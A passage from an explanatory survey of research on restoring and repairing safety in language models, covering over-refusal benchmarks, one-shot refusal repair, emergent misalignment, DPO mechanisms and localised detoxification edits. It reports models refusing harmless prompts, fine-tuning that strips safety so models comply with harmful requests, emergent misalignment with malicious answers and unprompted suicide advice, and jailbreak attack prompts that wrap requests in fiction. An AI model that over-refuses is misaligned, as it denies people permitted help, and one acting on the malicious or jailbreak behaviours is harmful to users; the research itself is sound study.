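General benchmarks showed no sign of reduced performance. The first three columns below show accuracy in percent on question-answering and common-sense tests. The last column shows how often ChatGPT chose LLaMA 7B's response over that of an older OpenAI model.

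| Safety examples added | BoolQ | OpenBookQA | PIQA | Preferred by ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.16 | 34.8 | 79.65 | 30.17% |
| 100 | 76.88 | 34.2 | 79.65 | 31.17% |
| 500 | 77.13 | 34.8 | 79.54 | 34.17% |
| 1,000 | 77.16 | 35.2 | 79.33 | 30.83% |
| 2,000 | 77.09 | 34.6 | 79.33 | 33.00% |

The model with 2,000 safety examples nevertheless responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 harmless prompts, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" With only 50 prompts, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, but the rate rose as the number of safety examples grew. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. If so, a developer could reduce the problem by adding such prompts with helpful answers, as well as by cutting the number of refusals in the training data.

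### How researchers measure over-refusal

The 50 prompts came from an early version of *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023). The full test has 250 safe prompts, all written by hand, in ten groups of 25. One group uses words with a second, harmless meaning ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"). Others place violent words in a harmless setting, such as a video game, or ask about historical events or the private details of fictional characters.

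The researchers also made 200 unsafe prompts by changing the safe ones as little as possible. For example, killing a Python process becomes killing a person. These prompts are necessary because a model that answers everything would get a perfect score on the safe prompts.

Two people read each response and classified it as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal. A partial refusal might condemn killing time at the airport and then suggest ways to do it. The table shows the results on the safe prompts. A system prompt is a set of instructions the operator places before the user's message.

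| Model (2023) | Full refusal | Partial refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% |
| Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | 14% | 15.6% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% |

Mistral's result without a system prompt was near-perfect, but the model also complied with extremely unsafe requests. GPT-4 answered nearly all the safe prompts and refused all but one of the unsafe ones. Removing the system prompt halved Llama 2's combined refusal rate without changing its weights, so a study that compares a model before and after a repair has to keep the system prompt fixed.

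Röttger and colleagues attribute the refusals to lexical overfitting, in which the model responds more to particular words than to the meaning of the request. That can't be the whole cause, since Llama 2 often identified a question as being about a video game and refused anyway.

A set of 250 handwritten prompts is small, and developers can train on it once it is public. *OR-Bench* (2024) describes an automated way to generate such prompts in large numbers. It counts a refusal as over-refusal if a safe and plausible answer exists. The definition also covers borderline requests, such as a shop owner asking about common shoplifting methods, where people may disagree about what a safe answer is.

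### Why perplexity misses it

The Wikipedia articles often used to measure perplexity contain no requests for the model to refuse. Even on text that includes requests, over-refusal would have little effect on perplexity, because a refusal depends mostly on the first few tokens of the reply.

Suppose the correct answer to a harmless question has 100 tokens, and a repair lowers the first token's probability from 0.9 to 0.1 but leaves the other 99 probabilities unchanged. The average NLL rises by ln(0.9/0.1)/100, or about 0.022, which raises perplexity by 2.2%. If the remaining 0.9 of the first token's probability goes to words that begin a refusal, the model refuses this question nine times out of ten.

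Multiple-choice benchmarks can also miss over-refusal. They usually compare the probabilities the model gives to the listed answers, and a refusal isn't on the list. Bianchi and colleagues did not report perplexity, but their flat benchmark scores show how much over-refusal these tests can miss.

### Restoring a model with a single refusal

Much smaller sets can work when the model was safe to begin with. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) took models that refused harmful requests, damaged them by fine-tuning, and then trained them for 10 passes on one example. In the example, a user asks how to bypass system security checks and the assistant declines in two short sentences. The table shows the share of 330 harmful requests with which each model complied.

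| Model | Original | After 100 harmful examples | After one refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

The models also kept the useful skills they had learned from the damaging data. When that data combined a set of maths problems with 100 harmful examples, Llama solved 84.7% of the test problems both before and after the repair. Zhang and colleagues could fine-tune GPT-4.1 only through OpenAI's service, which required at least 10 examples, so they used 10. The repair reduced GPT-4.1's compliance with harmful requests from 12.4% to zero.

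Repairing Llama 2 7B took about a minute on a GPU. The only other method in the comparison that fully restored the model's safety added almost two and a half hours to training.

The selection procedure searched 256 candidates for a refusal that would bring the damaged model's predictions close to the original's on harmful prompts, while changing them as little as possible on the new task. It measured both with the KL divergence, which requires a copy of the original model. The search may not be essential, because three different general refusals each cut a damaged Llama 2's compliance from 95.2% to 0.3% or less. Refusals about a specific kind of harm were less reliable. One about hate, harassment and violence left compliance at 12.4%, and one about malware at 16.4%.

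After repair, all three models in the table complied with fewer harmful requests than they had originally. They may have become safer, or they may now refuse more requests that sound sensitive, including harmless ones. Zhang and colleagues did not test for over-refusal. The repaired models did about as well as before on 80 open-ended questions, which rules out blanket refusal, but questions about writing, science and coding seldom resemble harmful requests. Using more safety examples lowered task performance noticeably and added little safety.

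### Restoring a model with ordinary answers

A repair set for a damaged model need not contain refusals. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

Thirty-five updates on secure code, with four examples in each, cut the share of misaligned answers to 0.1%, which was a single ambiguous case. The same number of updates on correct health advice cut it to 0.5%. Thirty-five updates of four examples make 140 examples, but the researchers give the number as 120 in one place and 200 in another.

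After training on health advice, the model was still more likely to write insecure code than after training on secure code. Data from another domain seems to have stopped the bad behaviour from spreading but done less to correct the model's original habit. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to normal levels after 180 updates. The team claims only that light fine-tuning reverses this particular kind of misalignment.

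A version of GPT-4o without safety training sometimes recommended suicide to users unprompted, and fine-tuning it on harmless text written by people made this more common. GPT-4o generated the secure code and correct health advice that worked as repairs. The source of the data might explain the different results, but the two experiments also differ in the model and the behaviour, so they don't show whether it does.

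### The cost to reasoning

Small changes in short-answer benchmark scores may not predict how safety training affects reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. *SAVeR²*, a 2026 paper on safety training for such models, defines the "safety tax" as the drop in a model's reasoning performance after this training.

In *Safety Tax* (2025), training on direct refusals lowered reasoning accuracy by 15.16 points in a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and by 14.64 points in the LIMO model. Training on another safety set, SafeChain, lowered accuracy less but also removed less harmful behaviour. These results concern refusal training in general, so they don't establish how much accuracy a model would lose from training on a few dozen examples.

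The way a safety set is written may explain part of the loss of reasoning ability. Developers often take its reasoning and answers from another model or from people, whose writing differs from the target model's. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tests a method that rewrites such a set to match the target model's own output. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on direct refusals, the method improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% while preserving safety. The loss was also greater when the training text differed more from the model's own. The self-generated repair sets of 2022 used a similar idea.

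### Why so few examples can be enough

Eighty answers, let alone one refusal, contain too little information to teach a model an entirely new way of responding. A common explanation for why such small sets work, called reactivation, is that the model has already learned the desired behaviour and the examples only make it more likely. Solaiman and Dennison suggested this in 2021, speculating that GPT-3 was drawing on similar text from its original training.

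Bianchi and colleagues found limited evidence of the same thing. Even when trained without safety examples, their models gave safe answers when asked whether they agreed with a hateful claim, but wrote in its favour when instructed to. The models could produce a disapproving response, but whether they did depended on how the request was worded.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found stronger evidence in the models' activations. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many features, to compare GPT-4o before and after the harmful fine-tuning. One feature that became more active normally responds to quotes from morally questionable characters in web text. Adding this feature to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the damaged models' activations suppressed such answers. The fine-tuning had apparently strengthened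 a character that GPT-4o could already imitate.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to four open models. Harmful fine-tuning strengthened features linked to deception and manipulation, and weakened those linked to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. Adjusting single features brought misaligned models almost back to their original rates of misalignment. If the safe behaviour is only weakened, a small repair set can plausibly restore it.

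Zhang and colleagues offer a more mathematical account. For each weight matrix, the gradient (the change that would most quickly lower the loss) is itself a matrix. A singular value decomposition splits it into simple parts:

g = Σ σᵢ · uᵢvᵢᵀ

Here uᵢ and vᵢ are directions, and σᵢ is the strength of part i. In four models, the 20 strongest parts accounted for 86% to 95% of Σ σᵢ². The directions from a single general refusal also overlapped with those from the whole safety set, with scores of 0.75 to 0.94 out of 1. Different refusals therefore push the weights in similar directions, so a single refusal can replace many.

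Some of this concentration has nothing to do with safety. The gradient from a text of n tokens can have at most n such parts in any weight matrix, so every short text gives a simple gradient. The overlap between different refusals is better evidence. Zhang and colleagues also prove, under assumptions about the shape of the loss, that the number of training steps needed depends on how many directions matter, not on how many parameters the model has. The proof covers how quickly the model learns its training example, not whether it will then refuse other requests.

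If the explanation is right, a single refusal should not be enough for base models, because they were never trained to refuse and have no such habit to restore. They should need more examples, and how many should depend on how often the desired behaviour appears in their training text. Polite prose is common on the web, so a small set might make a base model more polite. Solaiman and Dennison warn that the method may work less well for cultures with little text in the training data.

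The published results fit this prediction but do not test it properly. Bianchi and colleagues started from base models and needed hundreds of refusals, while Zhang and colleagues needed one. But Bianchi and colleagues were also training their models on 20,000 other examples to follow instructions, and they used LoRA and a different measure of harm. PALMS also started from base models and changed them with 80 texts, though those texts taught answers instead of refusals. Fine-tuning on a few dozen examples has also made some base models collapse.

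Zhang and colleagues tested only models with earlier safety training, and the GPT-4o model that the OpenAI team restored also had it. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how many examples it takes to detoxify a base model. A fair test would train a base model and a damaged version of its safety-trained counterpart on the same few examples with the same settings. A restored model is also not necessarily secure, since later fine-tuning can remove its safety again.

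## 2024 to 2025: Training on pairs of toxic and clean continuations

Each training pair consists of a clean and a toxic continuation of the same prompt, and training makes the clean one more probable relative to the toxic one. DAPT and curated answers, by contrast, use only examples of what the model should write.

### 24,576 pairs without human writers

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) generated such pairs automatically, using sentences from WikiText-2 as prompts. GPT-2 medium wrote the clean continuations by always choosing the most probable next token, so this half of the set is the model's own text, as in Wang and colleagues' 2022 repairs. Lee, Bai and colleagues produced the toxic continuations by using PPLM to steer the model toward toxicity, guided by a simple classifier they had trained on 561,808 online comments labelled toxic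 or non-toxic. Gehman and colleagues had tested PPLM for the opposite purpose, making GPT-2 less toxic.

Lee and colleagues stopped training once the loss on held-out pairs no longer improved. This took about 6,700 pairs (6,000 in an earlier version of the paper), roughly a quarter of the set.

### The DPO loss

They trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023 as a simpler way to train models on human preferences. For one pair, the loss is

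loss = −log σ( β · ( log[p(clean) / q(clean)] − log[p(toxic) / q(toxic)] ) )

Here p(clean) is the probability that the model in training assigns to the whole clean continuation, and q(clean) is the probability that the unrepaired model assigns to it. Each continuation, clean or toxic, has a log-ratio, log(p/q), which is positive if training has made the continuation more probable, negative if less probable, and zero if the two models agree. The constant β scales the difference between the two log-ratios, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts the result to a number between 0 and 1.

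Before the first update, both log-ratios are zero, so σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. If training then makes the clean continuation 2.7 times as probable as before (a log-ratio of +1) and the toxic one a twentieth as probable (a log-ratio of −3), the gap between the log-ratios is 4. Multiplying the gap by a β of 0.1, the value Lee and colleagues used, gives 0.4. Since σ(0.4) is about 0.599, the loss falls to about 0.513.

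A 60-token continuation becomes a twentieth as likely if the probability of each token falls by only about 5%.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. It would also be 0.513 if the clean continuation had a log-ratio of −1 and the toxic one −5, so both can become less probable as long as the toxic one falls further. If the two continuations begin with the same words, those words cancel out of the gap, and training acts from the first word that differs.

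Each pair also loses influence as the model learns it. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap is −β · σ(−β · gap). Its size is 0.05 at the start, 0.040 at a gap of 4 and 0.002 at a gap of 40. A larger β makes the slope shrink sooner, which keeps the repaired model closer to the unrepaired one.

### What DPO achieved

Lee and colleagues repaired GPT-2 medium and the base version of Llama 2 7B. They measured average toxicity on the 1,199 challenge prompts with Perspective, and perplexity on WikiText-2. They also had the models continue 2,000 Wikipedia sentences and calculated an F1 score for the word overlap between each continuation and the real one.

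| Model | Toxicity | Perplexity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium, unrepaired | 0.453 | 21.7 | 0.193 |
| GPT-2 medium, after DPO | 0.208 | 23.34 | 0.195 |
| Llama 2 7B, unrepaired | 0.359 | 6.10 | 0.227 |
| Llama 2 7B, after DPO | 0.138 | 6.59 | 0.194 |

In both models, toxicity fell by more than half and perplexity rose by about 8%. The F1 score of the generated text held steady in GPT-2 but dropped by about 15% in Llama 2. The perplexity figures come from WikiText-2, which also supplied the prompts for the repair set, so the rise may be larger on other text.

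DPO has since become a common baseline for repairs that change only some layers. Li and Wang found that its results depend little on which pairs a developer selects.

After DPO, GPT-2 still ranked some toxic words highly. Its most probable next word for the prompt "You are such a piece of" changed from a swearword to "work", but the swearword was still third.

### What changes inside GPT-2

To see why, Lee and colleagues looked at the model's feed-forward layers. GPT-2 medium keeps a list of 1,024 numbers for each position in the text, and each of its 24 layers adds to those numbers. After the last layer, the model compares the list with a vector for every word in its vocabulary and gives the highest probabilities to the words that match best.

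Each layer includes a feed-forward network of 4,096 neurons. A neuron has a key vector, which determines how strongly it responds to the current list x, and a value vector, which it adds to the list in proportion to that response:

feed-forward output = Σ mᵢ · vᵢ, with mᵢ = f(kᵢ · x)

Here kᵢ is the key vector of neuron i, vᵢ is its value vector, and f is a fixed function that brings the response close to zero when the key and the list do not match. Adding mᵢvᵢ multiplies the weight of each word w in the final probabilities by exp(mᵢ · e_w · vᵢ), where e_w is the word's vector. An active neuron therefore makes some words more probable and others less.

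Lee and colleagues' comment classifier had learned a direction in the model's activations that separates toxic text from clean text with 94% accuracy. They searched for the value vectors closest to this direction and kept 128. The words these vectors promote mostly fit the label "toxic". One vector promotes swearwords, another "delusional" and "arrogant", and another "disgrace" and "coward". When they subtracted the swearword vector from the last layer's activations while GPT-2 was writing, toxicity fell from 0.453 to 0.305, which is good evidence that such vectors influence the output.

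DPO left the toxic vectors almost unchanged. Every part of the repaired model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the same part of the original, where 1 means an identical direction. But the toxic neurons responded less strongly. Very small changes to many value vectors in earlier layers added up to a consistent shift in the list of numbers, so it matched the toxic neurons' key vectors less closely.

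Llama 2 has gated feed-forward layers, in which one set of weights can switch a neuron off regardless of what the rest of the layer computes. The researchers did not find the same shift in this model. Instead, DPO had lowered the activity of the toxic neurons through the gates and the weights they control. The vectors that promote toxic words remain in both models, so the toxic behaviour can return if something activates them again.

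Lee and colleagues suspect that the changes are so small and widespread because DPO keeps the model close to its unrepaired version. Many tiny adjustments disturb ordinary predictions less than a few large ones.

### How much do the toxic neurons explain?

*Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, a 2024 workshop paper, reports that switching off the most toxic neurons accounted for only 31.8% of DPO's reduction in toxicity. If DPO worked by suppressing a small set of toxic neurons, switching them off directly should have reduced toxicity by about as much.

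In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, ran a larger test on four models with the same 24,576 pairs. In each unrepaired model, they fixed the activations of chosen neurons at their average values in the DPO model and measured how far toxicity fell. They scored toxicity with Detoxify instead of Perspective, so their scores differ from the earlier ones even for GPT-2.

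| Model | Unrepaired | After DPO | 256 most toxic neurons only | Share of DPO's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% |

The share of the drop in toxicity that came from the toxic neurons was largest in GPT-2, the model on which Lee and colleagues had developed most of their explanation, and close to zero in Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2.

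Yang and colleagues attribute the rest to small shifts across the whole network. After DPO, 52% to 58% of all feed-forward neurons contributed less to the toxic direction and the others contributed more, but the decreases outweighed the increases. Some of the decrease came from greater activity in neurons whose value vectors point away from toxicity, so DPO strengthened opposing signals as well as weakening toxic ones.

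When the researchers patched every neuron whose toxic contribution had fallen, toxicity dropped to between 0.138 and 0.278, close to DPO's result or better. A large reduction is hardly surprising, because they chose the neurons that DPO had moved in the helpful direction, and these made up more than half the network. The result shows that the effect is widespread but doesn't identify a mechanism.

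A second experiment avoids this problem because it needs no information from the repaired model. Yang and colleagues took the 55% of neurons whose value vectors pointed most clearly towards or away from toxicity, and changed each one's activation by 1% in the direction that should reduce toxicity. This reduced toxicity to 0.203 in GPT-2, 0.241 in Llama 3.1, 0.216 in Gemma 2 and 0.125 in Mistral, as low as with DPO or lower. Many small shifts are therefore enough to match DPO's reduction in toxicity, although F1 fell in all four models.

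The two accounts lead to different predictions. If a few toxic neurons account for most of the effect, a developer could repair only those neurons, and toxicity should return mainly through them. If the effect comes from thousands of small shifts, repairing a few hundred neurons should achieve little, and a small disturbance almost anywhere in the network could weaken the effect. The patching results favour the many small shifts, particularly in the newer models. They do not show that the toxic neurons are harmless, because activating a few of them may be enough to produce toxic text even if quieting them was not the main reason the model stopped producing it.

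Both accounts also depend on treating toxicity as a single direction. Yang and colleagues split it into three directions in GPT-2, which roughly matched swearing, mild insults and sexual terms. About 75% of value vectors pointed towards at least one of these directions and away from at least one other. Whether a neuron counts as toxic can therefore depend on the kind of toxicity.

### A higher price in newer models

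Yang and colleagues' results also suggest that DPO can raise perplexity by far more than the 8% that Lee and colleagues found. The increase was 7% in GPT-2 medium, 28% in Mistral 7B, 72% in Gemma 2 2B and 112% in Llama 3.1 8B. Yang and colleagues report the logarithm of perplexity, which makes the changes look small. In Llama 3.1 8B, the logarithm rose from 1.94 to 2.69, which means that perplexity rose from about 7.0 to 14.7.

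Their learning rate, ten times the one Lee and colleagues used, may be part of the reason. Gemma's figures are also less trustworthy than the others, because a perplexity of 100 before any repair is implausibly high for that model. In Llama 3.1, perplexity doubled but F1 barely changed (0.225 before and 0.221 after). In Llama 2, F1 worsened more than perplexity did. Checking only perplexity or only F1 would therefore have missed the larger loss in one of these two models.

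### Paraphrases that differ only in tone

Lee and colleagues' toxic continuations can differ from the clean ones in subject as well as tone. Pairs that say nearly the same thing in different tones should teach the model more precisely what to avoid. In *Contrastive Perplexity for Controlled Generation*, Klein and Nabi (2024) generated such pairs using a version of the chat model Vicuna-13B without safety training. For each sentence in their dataset, the model wrote several plain paraphrases and several that were as toxic as possible. For example, a pair might be "That's a stupid plan" and "Let's rethink this plan". Researchers call the toxic versions hard negatives because they are hard to tell from the clean ones by meaning alone.

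Their loss compares perplexities within a set of paraphrases. Let c be the average perplexity of the clean ones. Each paraphrase x gets a closeness score, and the loss is small when the clean paraphrases hold most of the total closeness:

s(x) = exp( −|perplexity(x) − c| )

loss = −log( Σ s(clean) / [ Σ s(clean) + α · Σ s(toxic) ] )

The weight α, which was 1.0 or 1.1, sets how much the toxic paraphrases count. The published formula also divides each score by a temperature, but the temperature cancels out. For example, suppose α is 1, two clean paraphrases have perplexities of 9 and 11, and one toxic paraphrase has a perplexity of 10.5. The average c is 10, the closeness scores are 0.37 for each clean paraphrase and 0.61 for the toxic one, and the loss is 0.60. If training raises the toxic paraphrase's perplexity to 14, its closeness score and the loss both fall to 0.02.

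A toxic perplexity of 6 would give the same loss, because the formula measures only distance from c, not direction. The toxic paraphrase would then be the most probable of the three. In practice, training raised perplexity on toxic text as intended, from 5.04 to 7.94 in Mistral 7B.

For the test, each model continued toxic and racist statements about social groups, and HateBERT, a classifier for abusive language, classified the output. Mistral 7B's toxicity fell from 33.1% to 4.3%, averaged over five training runs. WikiText-2 perplexity rose only slightly, from 7.20 to 7.27. Accuracy on ten benchmarks mostly changed by a point or less, with the largest drop on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, from 71% to 68%. Perplexity on harmless sentences from Klein and Nabi's validation set rose more, by 18%, from 3.03 to 3.59.

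The other base models did less well. Falcon 7B's output was still toxic in 36.6% of cases, down from 58.9%. For Llama 2 7B, the toxic share fell from 76.9% to 11.4%, but the output lost most of its connection to the prompt. Their similarity in meaning, where 1 is identical, fell from 0.84 to 0.24. Some decline was welcome because the model had often repeated the prompt, but Klein and Nabi treat values below 0.3 as a sign of degenerate text.

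The paper's most useful experiment tested training on each kind of paraphrase alone. With only the clean paraphrases, Mistral's toxicity rose to 65.1%, because the model did not learn how to respond to a toxic prompt and became more likely to copy it. With only the toxic paraphrases, which training made less probable, toxicity fell to zero, but the model wrote strings of single characters because it had no examples of what to write instead. Training on one paraphrase of each kind per sentence was enough to reduce toxicity to 17.2%.

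Klein and Nabi also trained Mistral with DPO and two other preference methods:

| Method | Toxicity | Training time compared with contrastive perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive perplexity | 4.3% | 1 |
| DPO | 7.4% | 2.3 |
| PPO (reinforcement learning) | 13.9% | 4 |
| SimPO (DPO without the unrepaired model) | 28.3% | 3.5 |

The advantage over DPO is three percentage points, about as large as the reported spread in DPO's results, so it may not be real. The time saving is clearer. One training run with LoRA took about 1.5 hours on a single GPU. Finding good settings took much longer, and Klein and Nabi estimate that all their experiments and tuning took about 2,500 GPU hours.

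### Guidance at every word

DPO and contrastive perplexity both compare finished texts. In *Attribute Controlled Fine-tuning for Large Language Models*, Meng, Mehrabi and colleagues (2024) instead estimated how likely each possible next word was to lead to a clean finished text. They had the model write many texts, labelled them with a toxicity classifier, and trained a smaller auxiliary model on the labels. Given the opening of a text, this smaller model predicts the chance that the full text will pass the classifier.

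The predictions define a target for the repair. Write p(v) for the model's probability for the next word v, and R(v) for the chance that the text ends up clean if v comes next:

target(v) ∝ p(v) · R(v)

In the earlier example, a model that had written "He is a complete" gave "stranger" a probability of 0.5 and "gentleman" and "idiot" 0.25 each. Suppose R is 0.9 for the two harmless words and 0.1 for the insult. Multiplying each probability by R gives 0.45, 0.225 and 0.025. Scaled to add up to 1, these become 0.64 for "stranger", 0.32 for "gentleman" and 0.04 for "idiot". Both harmless words become more probable, whereas training on the clean sentence alone made "gentleman" less probable along with "idiot".

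The full loss adds this target to ordinary training:

loss = NLL(training text) + λ · KL(p ‖ target)

A larger λ pulls the model harder towards the target. Because the target depends on the model, Meng and colleagues repeated the cycle of writing, labelling and training five times. Running the steps in parallel tripled the speed and gave about the same result. For ordinary text, they replaced the target with the unrepaired model's predictions, which turns the second term into the KL penalty that other repairs use.

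They repaired Llama 7B with equal amounts of Wikipedia text and ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups. The toxicity column gives the share of continuations that the ToxiGen classifier labeled toxic. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

| Llama 7B | Toxicity | MMLU | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired | 23.0% | 35.1% | 75.6% |
| Training on the same data with toxic texts removed | 21.9% | 34.6% | 75.1% |
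| Reinforcement learning | 15.2% | 33.6% | 73.2% |
| Attribute control, no KL penalty on ordinary text | 13.6% | 30.4% | 71.9% |
| Attribute control with the penalty | 14.2% | 33.9% | 73.6% |

Removing toxic texts had very little effect, much as training on clean paraphrases alone had failed with Mistral. Without the KL penalty, MMLU accuracy fell from 35.1% to 30.4%. Blind guessing scores 25%, so the model lost almost half of its margin over chance. With the penalty, it recovered most of the lost accuracy, but toxicity was 0.6 points higher.

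Meng and colleagues also repaired Llama with a range of values for λ and plotted toxicity against common-sense accuracy. Raising λ reduced both. At any given level of toxicity, their method kept more accuracy than the others they tested, but they plotted those only at the settings in the table. Its lead over reinforcement learning is only one point of toxicity and less than half a point on each accuracy test. They did not test DPO, arguing that when a classifier already defines the goal, its score is a better training signal than a preference between two texts.

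One weakness is that the ToxiGen classifier both labelled the training examples and graded the repaired model. Hartmann and colleagues criticise the same double use in work that relies on Perspective. Klein and Nabi's results are less open to this objection because a chat model wrote their toxic examples and an unrelated classifier judged the outcome.

In a further experiment, Meng and colleagues trained Llama to recognise toxic comments. Ordinary fine-tuning improved its recognition but raised the average toxicity of its own writing, as scored by Perspective, from 0.315 to 0.344. Fine-tuning with the added target improved recognition almost as much and lowered the toxicity score to 0.288.

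### Does toxic training text make repair easier?

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to the original training. If a model has to learn what toxic text looks like to avoid it, removing such text from the training data might make a later repair harder.

They trained versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, from scratch on a filtered web corpus. They kept the amount of this clean text fixed and added posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse, in proportions from 0% to 25%. They trained each version twice and then applied several detoxification methods. The table shows average toxicity on 3,000 RealToxicityPrompts prompts, on a scale of 0 to 100.

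| Share of 4chan text | Before detoxification | After instruction training | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 31.15 | 28.00 | 29.67 |
| 10% | 46.08 | 25.78 | 13.02 |

The model with 10% forum text was about one and a half times as toxic as the clean one before DPO, but less than half as toxic after it. Its loss on web text was slightly higher (2.73 compared with 2.71), or about 2% in perplexity. The benefit levelled off above 10%, with toxicity after DPO at 13.19 for 15% forum text and 15.97 for 20%. The added posts helped much less with instruction training, which uses only examples of good answers.

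Having more toxicity to lose can't explain why the model that started out more toxic ended up less toxic than the clean one. Li and colleagues propose that a model trained on little toxic text represents toxicity in directions that overlap with those of unrelated concepts, so suppressing it also disturbs those concepts. More toxic examples should give toxicity a direction of its own. In a tiny artificial model, adding data about a rare feature reduced the overlap. The evidence in OLMo is less direct. Simple classifiers applied to the model's activations detected toxicity about one percentage point more accurately on average in the version trained with 25% forum text than in the clean one, although the gain was larger in the parts of the network where detection was most accurate.

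The preference pairs came from UltraFeedback, a general collection of better and worse answers, not from a toxicity repair set. This may be why DPO did so little for the clean model. Pairs that target toxicity directly, like those of Lee and colleagues, might have improved the clean model much more and narrowed the gap. Li and colleagues did not test this, and they trained only one size of model, on at most 26 billion tokens.

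These results suggest that the same repair set may work less well on a model trained on heavily filtered text, even though that model starts out less toxic.

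## 2024 to 2025: Updating only the layers that produce the toxic text

DAPT and DPO usually change every layer of a model, including layers that may have little to do with toxicity. Several research groups have instead tried to find the layers most responsible for toxic output, a step they call localisation, and change only those. They hope that changing fewer weights will do less damage elsewhere. The studies of DPO give some reason to doubt that changing a few layers is enough, because DPO's effect came mostly from small shifts across the whole network. However, every layer adds to the same list of activations, so a large enough change in one layer could outweigh what the others contribute.

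### DINM: one layer and one example

Localisation was already common in knowledge editing, a group of methods for correcting single facts in a trained model, such as the name of a country's president. Most of these methods find the weights to change by tracing the subject of a sentence, in this case the country. A harmful request often has no clear subject, especially if someone has wrapped it in a long fictional scene to get past the model's refusals. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*, therefore developed a method that compares whole answers. They call it DINM (Detoxifying with Intraoperative Neural Monitoring), and it works as follows:

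1. Take one harmful request, a safe answer and an unsafe answer.
2. Run both answers through the model and record the activations h after every layer.
3. Pick the layer where the two sets of activations are furthest apart, meaning the layer with the largest ‖h(safe) − h(unsafe)‖.
4. In that layer, train only the second matrix of the feed-forward network, which holds the value vectors, and freeze everything else. Stop after 10 updates.

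DINM's loss is 0.1 times the negative log-likelihood of the safe answer, plus a KL penalty for drifting from the unrepaired model on a harmless request. DINM also appends two sentences to every user's request. The first is a request for a correct answer "If the user's request is reasonable".

GPT-4 wrote 540 harmful questions in nine categories, and the researchers combined them with 48 attack prompts, texts designed to trick a model into complying. For each of 1,350 test examples, they edited a fresh copy of the model and then tested it on other questions and attack prompts. A classifier they had trained on 1,800 hand-labelled examples labelled each response as safe or unsafe. Llama 2 7B Chat had earlier safety training, while Mistral 7B is a base model. The table shows the share of safe responses when both the question and the attack prompt were new.

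| | Llama 2 7B Chat | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired | 21.2% | 48.7% |
| Added sentences only | 55.3% | 74.8% |
| Edited layer only | 52.2% | 60.6% |
| Both (DINM) | 77.5% | 93.6% |

In this test, the added sentences did more than the edit, even though they don't change the model. The edit did better when Wang and colleagues averaged over five tests, including easier ones such as the request used for the edit. On average, the edit alone gave 81.7% safe responses in Llama 2 and 80.3% in Mistral, compared with 64.8% and 71.6% for the sentences alone. So the models did learn something general from the single example, but the headline results of 87% and 97% safe responses, averaged over the four tests of generalisation, also depend on the added sentences.

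Editing a model to address one category of harm also made it safer in others. After an edit based on a request from one category, Llama 2 responded safely to more than 70% of the requests from the other categories that had drawn unsafe responses before the edit, and Mistral to more than 95%.

The edited models often repeated themselves. Asked where to sell stolen art, Mistral wrote that such sales are against the law and then kept repeating the sentence. Accuracy on TriviaQA, the test of factual knowledge, fell from 55.2% to 53.4% in Llama 2 and from 51.2% to 47.5% in Mistral. Part of this drop came from the models refusing harmless questions. When asked which city is the seat of the International Criminal Court, they usually apologised and said they had no opinions.

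The loss of accuracy also depends on the example used for the edit. The TriviaQA scores come from models edited on one request about stolen art. When Wang and colleagues edited Mistral on each of three examples, its accuracy was 47.5%, 44.6% and 36.6%, so the published score is the best of the three. They did not separately test the models on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

In their comparison, DPO training on the full set of examples brought Mistral to 93.7% safe responses, close to DINM's 97.1%, but left TriviaQA accuracy at 6.1%, far below DINM's 42.9%. Most of this loss came from the ordinary fine-tuning before DPO, which had already reduced accuracy to 10.3%. A gentler first stage might have made the comparison much closer.

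### Did DINM find the toxic layer?

In Mistral, DINM selected the last of the 32 layers for all 1,350 examples. In Llama 2, it selected layer 29 for 85% of them. This could mean that toxicity is concentrated in one place, or it could be a side effect of the measure. Each layer adds its output to the activations, so they tend to grow towards the end of the network, and so does the distance between any two texts. Measuring the distance between two safe answers as well would have shown whether the large distances in late layers are specific to toxicity.

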